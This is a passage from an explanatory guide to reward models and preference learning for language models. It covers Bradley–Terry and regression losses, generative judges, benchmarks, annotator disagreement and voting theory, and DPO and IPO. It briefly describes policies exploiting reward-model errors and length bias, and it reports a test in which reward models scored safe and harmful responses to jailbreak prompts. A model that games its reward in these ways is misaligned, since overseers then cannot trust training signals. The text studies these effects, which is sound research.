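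### Training on ratings instead

*Regression* reward models learn from ratings that annotators give to individual responses. Training minimises the squared difference between each rating and the model's output. The scores then have a fixed meaning and can be compared across prompts.

Earlier comparisons of the two approaches used different data for each. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators rated each response on a five-point scale, then said which of the two was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people judged most pairs. After removing pairs on which annotators disagreed too much or had no overall preference, the researchers had 6,766 pairs for training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with each method and tested the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse response.

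| Training method | RewardBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, standard loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, with a required margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, loss multiplied by preference strength | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then the multiplied loss | 93.7 |

The margin version subtracts the preference strength (1, 2 or 3) from the score difference before applying $\sigma$, so a "much better" response needs a larger lead. The multiplied version counts a "much better" pair as three ordinary ones.

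Sampling error on this benchmark is about half a point per score, so 93.0 and 92.7 are effectively equal. The standard loss probably does a little worse because it ignores how strong the preference is. The researchers conclude that the format of the data matters less than using all the information in it. Ratings do miss some distinctions, since annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness rating.

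These are 2024 results from one dataset and one starting model. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) supports combining the methods. Its model with 7 billion parameters, trained to produce both kinds of output from a shared network, outperformed a baseline with 70 billion.

### Reward models that write out a judgment

A *scalar* reward model outputs only a number. *RightDiff* (2026) notes that such models take little compute and are often strong on data similar to their training data, but don't explain why one response is better. A *generative reward model* keeps the language model's ability to write text. In the common pairwise form, it reads the prompt and both responses, writes a critique, and ends with a verdict such as "A".

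The simplest training method treats the verdict as the next token to predict. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, give the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\phi(\text{correct verdict} \mid \text{instructions},\, x,\, y_a,\, y_b),$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the generative reward model. Unlike a scalar model, it does not have to derive its verdicts from separate scores, so it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

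Preference pairs don't come with critiques, so models usually learn to write them through reinforcement learning. The model writes several critiques for each pair, each with a verdict. Each output gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the annotator's label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO reinforces the outputs that scored above average.

The weakness of this method is that a bad critique often leads to the right verdict, because there are only two to choose from. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' critiques with human-written ones. They found flawed critiques behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model. These figures may be too high, because a sound critique could count as flawed if it raised different points from the human one. Adding a reward for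 matching the human critique raised the average accuracy of their own 7-billion-parameter model from 61.6% to 64.8%.

### Generative against scalar models

In 2024 the scalar models outperformed the generative ones. The generative models in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored 90.0 or less on RewardBench, and training them on human explanations gave worse results than training on the verdict alone. The researchers warn that their small dataset of free-form explanations may be the cause.

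Later results are more mixed. *GRAM* (2025) found that a scalar model did better on data like its training data, but a generative one did better on other data. On the seven test sets in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, three scalar models with 8 billion parameters averaged between 66% and 69%, while three generative ones with 7 billion averaged between 58% and 65%. Generative models with 32 billion parameters averaged 70–73%, compared with 72% for a scalar model with 70 billion. The researchers conclude that generative models benefit more from size than scalar ones. That is plausible, but the models also differed in training data and starting model.

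*RRC* provides a cleaner comparison because both types were trained from Llama 3.2 3B on the same labelled pairs. The generative model ranked responses significantly better, but most of this advantage disappeared in reinforcement learning.

The researchers attribute the problem to how verdicts are converted to scores. The usual method compares each response with a reference response and uses the probability of the verdict as the reward. Once the model has written a critique in favour of one response, that probability is often close to 0 or 1, so it no longer indicates how close the decision was.

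Written judgments also take more computation. A scalar score takes about as much as generating one token, while a written judgment can require generating hundreds. In reinforcement learning with 64 responses per prompt, a scalar model computes 64 scores, but comparing every pair would take 2,016 written judgments. Comparing each response with a single reference response reduces this to 64 judgments.

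Pairwise judges also have *position bias*: the order of the responses affects their verdict. People show some too. The annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* preferred the second response 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, although stronger models may simply have written more of the second responses. The paper cites much larger biases, between 25% and 75%, for earlier GPT-4 and Claude judges. Training on each pair in both orders raised the generative model's RewardBench score from 86.8 to 88.1. Developers can also run the judge in both orders, which doubles the computation. A scalar model reads each response separately, so it has no position bias.

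### Does a good test score mean a good policy?

The basic check on a reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs, meaning how often it gives the chosen response the higher score. Label noise limits this accuracy, so if 16% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reward model reaches only 84%.

Benchmarks reduce the noise by using responses whose quality is easier to verify. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, test whether the model prefers every correct answer to every wrong one without strongly favouring "red" over "green". The best model in the paper, a scalar one with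 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

Malik and colleagues then tested whether the benchmark score predicts performance on other tasks when a reward model picks the best of 16 responses. Across 113 reward models, the correlation was 0.87.

The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with PPO and 17 different reward models. The policy started at 54.1 on a set of nine tasks, and reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought it to about 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because they came from a different starting model. They recommend copying the training recipe of a good reward model instead of using the model itself. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), an earlier study of the original RewardBench, found that among top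 models, higher scores were associated with worse results after training.

Part of the explanation is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines *reward variance* as the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. If a reward model ranks every response correctly but gives them all scores between 0.50 and 0.51, changing the policy barely changes the expected reward, so training is slow. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times larger.

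The experiment trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and used an existing reward model as the true reward. One of the reward models compared had perfect accuracy but artificially compressed scores, and it improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to including the compressed model, and the experiment compared only a few reward models.

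The experiment used RLOO, an algorithm that does not rescale rewards within a group. GRPO does, so it would undo a uniform compression of the scores. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, where a policy can start to exploit the reward model's errors.

The source of a reward model's training pairs may matter more in practice. A reward model trained only on other models' responses had 76% accuracy on responses of that kind but 59% on the policy's own. When all the training pairs came from the policy, accuracy was 63% on other models' responses and 66% on the policy's own. Public benchmarks measure accuracy on other models' responses, while reinforcement learning depends on accuracy on the policy's own. For best-of-n sampling, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal whatever its variance, which fits the strong correlation that Malik and colleagues found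 for that method.

### Length bias

If annotators tend to choose longer answers, a reward model can learn to reward length itself, as in the two-entry example, and the policy will then write longer answers. After reinforcement learning with the best reward model from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the average answer grew from 1,729 to 2,200 characters, and the policy's win rate on a length-corrected version of the AlpacaEval test rose from 38.1% to 57.6%. The extra text was therefore probably not just padding, although the judge in that test was a language model.

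The more recent *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trained one policy with a generative reward model that had learned only from verdicts, and another with one that had also learned from human critiques. The second policy wrote shorter responses and won 52% of their direct comparisons, against 39% for the first. The verdict-only reward model also used words such as "comprehensive" and "detailed" more often in its critiques, which would fit a preference for long answers. But neither experiment isolates length, because that would require pairs of answers with the same content and different lengths.

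## Whose preferences does one score represent when people disagree?

A reward model gives each response a single score, even when its labels come from many people. The Bradley–Terry loss treats conflicting labels as random error around that score. Such conflicts often do come from errors, but sometimes annotators want different things, and the score then favours some annotators' preferences over others'. Voting theory, which studies how to combine individual rankings into a group choice, helps to work out whose preferences the score favours.

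### Error and real disagreement

If annotators agree on which response is better but sometimes pick the wrong one by accident, collecting many labels and taking the majority will nearly always give the right answer. But if 60% of people really prefer one response and 40% the other, extra labels only give a more precise estimate of that split.

Asking the same person twice can measure error by itself. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared responses to their own ChatGPT queries, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, so the true overall rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

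Suppose a person judges the same pair twice, and each answer independently matches their stable preference with probability $q$. The two answers then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 68% when $q = 0.8$. Two people with identical preferences and the same error rate would agree equally often. So error alone could explain the similar rate of agreement among InstructGPT's annotators, although their task was different.

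Agreement rates in other recent datasets vary widely. In *TaP* (2025), annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, though the calculation left out some samples. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels for each item. All three agreed on 39% of items and exactly two on 53%, so any two of them agreed about 57% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guesses. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators agreed on about a quarter of the items.

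Much of this variation comes from how the comparison is set up. More label options give people more ways to disagree, and similar responses are harder to tell apart. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found substantially higher agreement when it compared three systems of clearly different quality than when it compared six, several of which were similar.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) looked for differences between groups of annotators in MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs. Each group was unanimous on 2,885 pairs, and the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those.

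Some of this disagreement could come from mistakes rather than different values. If all four people had the same preferences and each independently made mistakes on 20% of pairs, unanimous groups would still choose opposite winners about 11% of the time (ignoring ties).

Both groups' labels also ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order, because many individual disagreements cancel out in a win rate. But with ten models spread over the same range, Jha estimates an 86% chance that switching from one group's labels to the other's would change the order. Reward models train on the individual labels, so their training data still contains the disagreements.

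Some disagreements come from different needs, not mistakes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The majority's labels train the reward model to give this information a low score, although it matters a great deal to the minority who need it. The researchers call the users' income *hidden context* because it affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model.

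### Five annotators, three responses

Suppose five annotators rank three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. Three annotators rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, and B beats C by five votes to zero.

| Response | Net votes | Borda score | Copeland score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +2 | 60% | +2 |
| B | +4 | 70% | 0 |
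| C | −6 | 20% | −2 |

A response's *Borda score* is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. B wins seven of its ten votes, so its Borda score is 70%. A response's *Copeland score* is the number of alternatives it beats by majority, minus the number that beat it. A response that beats every alternative by majority is the *Condorcet winner*, which here is A.

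Net votes and the Borda score put B first, because its unanimous win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. The Copeland score puts A first, because it counts a 3–2 win the same as a 5–0 win.

### Why a Bradley–Terry reward follows the Borda score

Now suppose a developer has unlimited comparisons for one prompt and can give every response its own score. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, and let $D$ be the distribution from which the developer draws the responses to compare. The Bradley–Terry loss is

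$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big].$$

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the scores minimising this loss rank responses by their Borda scores, as long as the minimum is finite. The derivative with respect to $r(y)$ is

$$D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\big].$$

At the minimum this is zero, so

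$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]}_{\text{Borda score of } y} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big].$$

This is the earlier identity between observed and expected wins, written for a whole population. The right-hand side is the same strictly increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

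In the example, the fitted rewards are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The fitted model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A. More data would not correct this error, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

Reinforcement learning can turn the small lead into a large one. If the starting model is equally likely to answer A or B, the optimal policy gives B 1.4 times as often as A with $\beta = 1$, and 21 times as often with $\beta = 0.1$.

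*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) proves that once a group's share of the labels passes a threshold, the learned ranking is exactly that group's ranking. In the example, the threshold is two thirds. If 70% of annotators ranked the responses A, B, C, the reward would rank them in that order too, however the other 30% ranked them.

### Reducing labels to majority votes

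When several people judge each pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice. In the example, the labels would record that A beats B, A beats C, and B beats C. Each response's win count is then the number of alternatives it beats by majority, so the reward ranks responses by Copeland score and puts A first.

The fit needs regularisation here because A never loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the Borda theorem with a penalty on squared scores, which covers this case. The penalty adds a term that also increases with $r(y)$, so the argument above still holds.

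Majority labels make sense if the minority votes are mistakes, but if those votes reflect real preferences, the labels hide that two of the five annotators put A last. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so there are no votes to combine. The reward model then averages over annotators by learning from different people's judgments of similar responses.

### Near-duplicate responses

The Borda score depends on which responses are being compared, so adding near-copies of one response can change the winner. Suppose the developer adds copies of A with slightly different wording. Annotators rank each copy where they ranked A, and split evenly when they compare the copies with each other. B loses 3–2 to every copy, so its score falls. With two added copies, A and B tie at 55%. With three, A leads 54% to 52%, although no annotator has changed their mind.

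Language models often produce a few main answers in many wordings, so near-copies are likely in practice. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but paraphrases are harder to find.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy from Procaccia and co-authors. The remedy represents responses as points in a space and weights each one by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response on the list. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. Four versions of A share roughly the weight that A had alone, so adding the extra versions barely affects the other scores.

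The proof assumes that preferences change smoothly with distance in that space. This assumption may fail for a maths solution, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, so the developer still has to decide which responses count as similar.

### Overruling everyone

If every annotator prefers one response to another, an unrestricted Bradley–Terry reward ranks the preferred response higher, because it also does at least as well against every other alternative. Lin and Brown apply this to safety. If avoiding unsafe behaviour matters more to every user than anything else, a reward learned from unlimited data ranks every safe behaviour above every unsafe one. They also trained a reward model for simulated robots on data in which one group supplied ten times as many labels as the others. The model scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but gave too much reward to what that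 group liked.

Real reward models are restricted because they score all responses with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and co-authors that a reward computed as a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide family of others, and later work extended it to more flexible reward models.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward model sees only a response's length and its number of sources. Three of five annotators always prefer the longer response and two always prefer the shorter one. When the lengths are equal, all five prefer the response with more sources. They compare four responses:

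| Response | Words | Sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | 100 | 0 |
| Q | 100 | 1 |
| R | 200 | 0 |
| S | 500 | 30 |

The best fit adds about 0.21 to the score for every hundred words and subtracts 0.01 for every source. Q therefore scores slightly below P, although all five annotators prefer Q.

This happens because annotators split 3–2 whether the longer response has 100 extra words or 400, while a weighted sum makes its lead four times as large at 400. A negative weight on sources corrects for this by lowering S's score, which improves the overall fit more than the mistake on P and Q worsens it.

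A large network can represent far more than two features, and training usually adjusts the features too. The theorem shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it does.

### Strength of preference

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose less consistently when their preference is weak. Averaging over a population can hide even this clue to how strongly each person prefers one option.

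If everyone is indifferent between two responses, the votes split evenly. They also split evenly if 80% of people value the second response 0.49 points higher and 20% value the first 4 points higher. In that case the first response is worth 0.41 points more on average, but this can't be learned from one vote per person, however many people vote. The Pell Grant example has the same structure.

*Distortion* measures how much average reward people can lose this way. It is the highest average reward any policy could achieve, divided by the average reward of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations that would cast the same votes. A distortion of 3 means that people may get, on average, only a third of the reward they could have had.

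Halpern and colleagues report bounds by Gölz and co-authors for a single prompt with at least three responses. Each annotator values every response between 0 and 1, and prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(r(y) - r(z))\big)$. A larger $\eta$ means more consistent choices. As $\eta$ grows:

- Bradley–Terry reward learning without a KL penalty has a worst-case distortion of at least about $\eta$ and at most a constant times $\eta^2$.
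- If each annotator makes only one comparison, every possible method has a worst-case distortion of at least about $\eta/2$.

More consistent annotators make the worst case worse because someone who always picks the response they prefer votes the same way whether they care a lot or a little.

### When the voters are prompts

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that the problem remains even when all annotators agree. The paper assumes that a language model has a fixed set of strategies from its earlier training, such as answering directly or checking its work, and that further training only changes which strategy it uses for which prompt. It treats each prompt as a voter that "prefers" the strategy that produces the more useful answer.

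In their central example, the model can't tell three prompts apart, so it has to use one strategy for all of them. These utilities satisfy the paper's conditions:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

A strategy earns two Borda points for each prompt where it is best and one for each where it is second. C is the most useful strategy overall, because it is nearly the best on two prompts and acceptable on the third. But it is never the best, and the Borda rule picks A, as would majority votes.

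The general theorem covers any training method that uses only comparisons, even with unlimited data and no labelling errors. For any starting model with $m$ strategies, there are utilities for which the trained model is worse than the best achievable model by a factor of at least order $\sqrt{m}$. The theorem assumes there are far more possible prompts than strategies or internal representations, so the model cannot learn the right strategy for each prompt separately. The result holds even if the utilities for each prompt lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

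Noisy choices do not necessarily help. Zhao and colleagues also consider annotators who choose each response with probability proportional to its utility, and in that case the shortfall can grow in proportion to $m$. Developers can learn from noise how strong preferences are only if they know how the two are related.

The researchers suggest that this explains why preference training has done little for reasoning. Backtracking, where a model questions and redoes its own steps, resembles C because it helps across many problems but looks unnecessary on most of them. For each of 50 questions, the researchers generated two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases.

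That is a reasonable choice between two correct answers, but it causes harm if the policy learns to backtrack less on problems where backtracking would have caught a mistake. The experiment used an AI judge and did not train a policy on its labels, so it supports only the first step of the explanation.

### The case for Borda

In the five-annotator example, there is a good argument for choosing B, since nobody ranks it last and two of the five rank A last. Those two also put C between B and A, which may mean they strongly dislike A, but a majority vote would not take this into account.

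Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over ones a narrow majority supports. The usual criticism is that it can reward bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. It can also miss a compromise, as in the example with three prompts, where ranks do not show that C was a close second.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a response's Borda score as its average percentile, which is the share of alternatives that each annotator considers worse, averaged over annotators. Very strong preferences therefore count for less than they would in an average of utilities. This hurts the low-income students, but it also prevents a small group with extreme views from deciding the outcome.

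They also prove that Borda and average utility give the same ranking if individual tastes vary around the average in the same way for every response, under a mild condition on that variation. The two rankings can differ when some responses divide people more than others.

Borda also gives annotators a reason to lie. If two of A's three supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's net votes would fall from +4 to 0 and A would win.

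### Predicting a range of scores

*Distributional preference learning* keeps some of the information about disagreement that a single score loses. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response. The probability that an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$ is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that attracts inconsistent labels gets a larger standard deviation. A second version, called categorical, outputs a probability for each of several fixed score levels.

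Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators chose the more helpful response in one half of the dataset and the less harmful response in the other. The reward model's input did not include which instruction applied to each pair.

The researchers first measured how much of the variation in scores came from the response and how much from hidden context. In the mean-and-deviation version, the response accounted for 89% of the variation after training on the helpfulness data alone, 77% on the harmlessness data alone, and 53% on both together. The method therefore detected that the combined data mixed two goals.

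They then tested the reward model on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful response, and they counted how often the model scored the harmful one higher. The cautious variants below ranked responses by the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution instead of the mean.

| Reward model, trained on both halves | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
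| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when it was used to avoid responses that might be very bad by one of the two standards. A standard model trained only on the harmlessness data did better still, at 3.7%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than guessing.

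These results are for reward models, not for policies trained with them. The predicted spread also combines real disagreement with labelling error, since both make labels inconsistent. A cautious policy could therefore avoid responses that are merely hard to judge.

### Asking annotators for more

Collecting slightly more data from each person can avoid some of these limits. With only one vote per person, a developer cannot tell an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons from the same person show which preferences go together. Halpern and colleagues report that this is enough to identify the types of annotator and how common each is, under some assumptions about how preferences depend on a response's features. A developer could then choose how to balance their interests. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can provide similar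 information.

Even a few ratings can help. Zhao and colleagues cite a method that keeps distortion below a fixed constant using a number of ratings proportional to only $\log^2 m$. They also suggest telling annotators to record a tie unless one response is significantly better, but this works only where a rough measure of success is enough.

Researchers can link several answers to one person only if the dataset records who gave each label. Jha could not compare annotator groups in HelpSteer2 because the public version contains only combined ratings, with no annotator identities. In PRISM, the problem is that only one person judged each conversation.

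### Cycles and Nash learning

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. If three annotators rank the responses A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. There is no Condorcet winner, and all three Borda scores are equal. Any ranking by a single score contradicts at least one majority.

*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids the single score. It uses a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one people would prefer. Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that people prefer a response from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$. Training looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

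$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This is the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to give the response people prefer. For a single prompt with no KL penalty, it is also a voting rule called a *maximal lottery*, which assigns each response a probability. In the cycle, the solution gives each response a third of the time, so no other policy can beat it on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, the policy always gives that response. Developers approach the equilibrium by training the policy against its own responses, usually with a KL penalty.

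Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, using the same voting pattern as the five-annotator example. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, for its favourite colour, with blue as A, red as B and green as C. They generated 2,048 comparisons from the simulated population and trained one policy with a reward model and another through self-play.

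The reward-model policy nearly always answered red, and the self-play policy nearly always answered blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, the reward-model policy switched to blue, while the self-play policy kept its answer. With cyclic preferences, the self-play policy gave each colour about a third of the time, while the reward-model policy settled on one colour.

The results match the theory, but the task had one prompt and three possible answers. It doesn't test whether a preference model can predict majorities accurately for long, open-ended responses.

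When each annotator makes one comparison, Nash learning also has a worst-case distortion of about $\eta/2$ under the assumptions of the earlier bounds, and no other method can improve on this by more than a small amount. Halpern and colleagues note that this guarantee still holds with a KL penalty if the learned policy is compared only with policies that stay as close to the starting model as it does.

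The method has drawbacks too. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect the outcome, but adding near-copies can, however similar they are. The method also follows the majority strictly. If 51% of people prefer A to every alternative and 49% consider A the worst response, the solution without a KL penalty always gives A.

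## How do preference pairs train a language model directly?

The methods so far first train a model to score responses, then train the policy on those scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate scoring model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss, but calculates each response's score from the ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the starting model's.

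### Deriving the loss

For a known reward, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the starting model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues solve the same equation for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term needs only two probabilities, which are cheap to compute, unlike $Z(x)$. But the Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the policy in training, the loss for one pair is

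$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the policy's *implicit reward*. A policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward, so fitting that reward to the labels trains the policy without a separate reinforcement learning step.

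This doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can express. As with an ordinary reward model, the labels don't determine the constant $c(x)$ added to the rewards for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, for any reward function some choice of this constant makes $Z(x) = 1$, so the reward equals exactly $\beta$ times the log-ratio.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 1 and lowered that of the rejected response by 2. The policy is now about 2.7 times as likely as the starting model to write the chosen response, and about a seventh as likely to write the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.1 and −0.2, so the margin is 0.3. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.57$, and the loss is $-\log 0.57 \approx 0.55$.

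As in reward-model training, the gradient weight is one minus the predicted chance, here 0.43. Gradient descent raises the chosen log-probability and lowers the rejected one, each with strength $\beta \times 0.43 = 0.043$. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight and still pushed the two probabilities apart, the language model could degenerate.

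### What one label asks for

If annotators always label a pair the same way, widening the margin between the two responses always lowers the loss, which never reaches zero. In the example, raising the margin from 0.3 to 3 cuts the loss from 0.55 to 0.05, and raising it to 6 cuts the loss to 0.002.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this makes the KL penalty ineffective. As in the fixed-list fit, a response that always wins gets an infinite score, so the optimal policy never gives the losing response, whatever the value of $\beta$. Such pairs are common when each pair has few labels. A pair with one label always looks unanimous, and if 80% of people would prefer one response, three annotators will all choose it about half the time.

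A separate reward model is trained with the same loss as DPO, and its optimum is also infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models avoid this problem in practice because they underfit, since regularisation keeps their scores finite and the KL penalty then works normally. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, although stopping training early helps. The explanation is plausible, but the paper's experiments use small problems with a fixed list of actions, not language models.

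A toy experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows how far a policy can overshoot the responses it is trained to prefer. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, initially wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per response. The researchers trained it with DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three such sections and the rejected response had two. Afterwards it averaged 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-section responses instead lowered the average to 4.4. That method trained the model to imitate responses with three sections, whereas the preference labels indicated only that more sections were better.

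### A finite target

*Identity preference optimisation* (IPO), from the same paper by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with the probability that a response beats one drawn at random from the comparison pool, which is the same quantity as the Borda score. Because this probability lies between 0 and 1, it cannot push the policy infinitely far from the reference policy.

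Let $h$ be the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's, which is 3 in the worked pair. The IPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The target comes from counting each pair in both orders. In one order the loss is $(h - 1/\beta)^2$, and in the other it is $h^2$. Their sum is smallest at $h = 1/(2\beta)$, halfway between 0 and $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, so training widens the example pair's gap from 3 to 5 and would narrow a gap of 8.

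For a prompt with only two responses and unlimited labels, the best gaps at $\beta = 0.1$ are:

| Share of people preferring the first response | Best gap, DPO | Best gap, IPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

The same $\beta$ doesn't mean the same strictness in DPO and IPO, so the absolute sizes matter less than the change between the last two rows. A single dissenter in a hundred changes DPO's value from infinite to finite but barely changes IPO's.

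With one label per pair, however, IPO gives every pair the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises this for weakening the signal from pairs with a clear winner and strengthening it for near-ties. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can also reach the target, with an IPO loss of zero, and still give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. If the rejected response's log-probability starts 8 higher and training shifts the difference by 5 in favour of the chosen response, the rejected response is still 3 higher, or about 20 times as likely.

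### An offset for strong preferences

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, keep the DPO loss but require a larger margin when one response is much better. They subtract an offset $\Delta$ from the margin before applying $\sigma$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\text{margin} - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(y_c) - \text{score}(y_r)\big).$$

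The scores can come from people's ratings or from a program. The function $f$ can be any increasing function, and $\alpha$ scales the offset. With an offset of 1, the worked pair's loss rises from 0.55 to 1.10 and its gradient weight from 0.43 to 0.67. A pair of nearly equal responses gets an offset near zero, so its loss barely changes.

The offset restores some information about the strength of a preference, but the gap can still grow without limit because the offset shifts the loss curve sideways without giving it a minimum.

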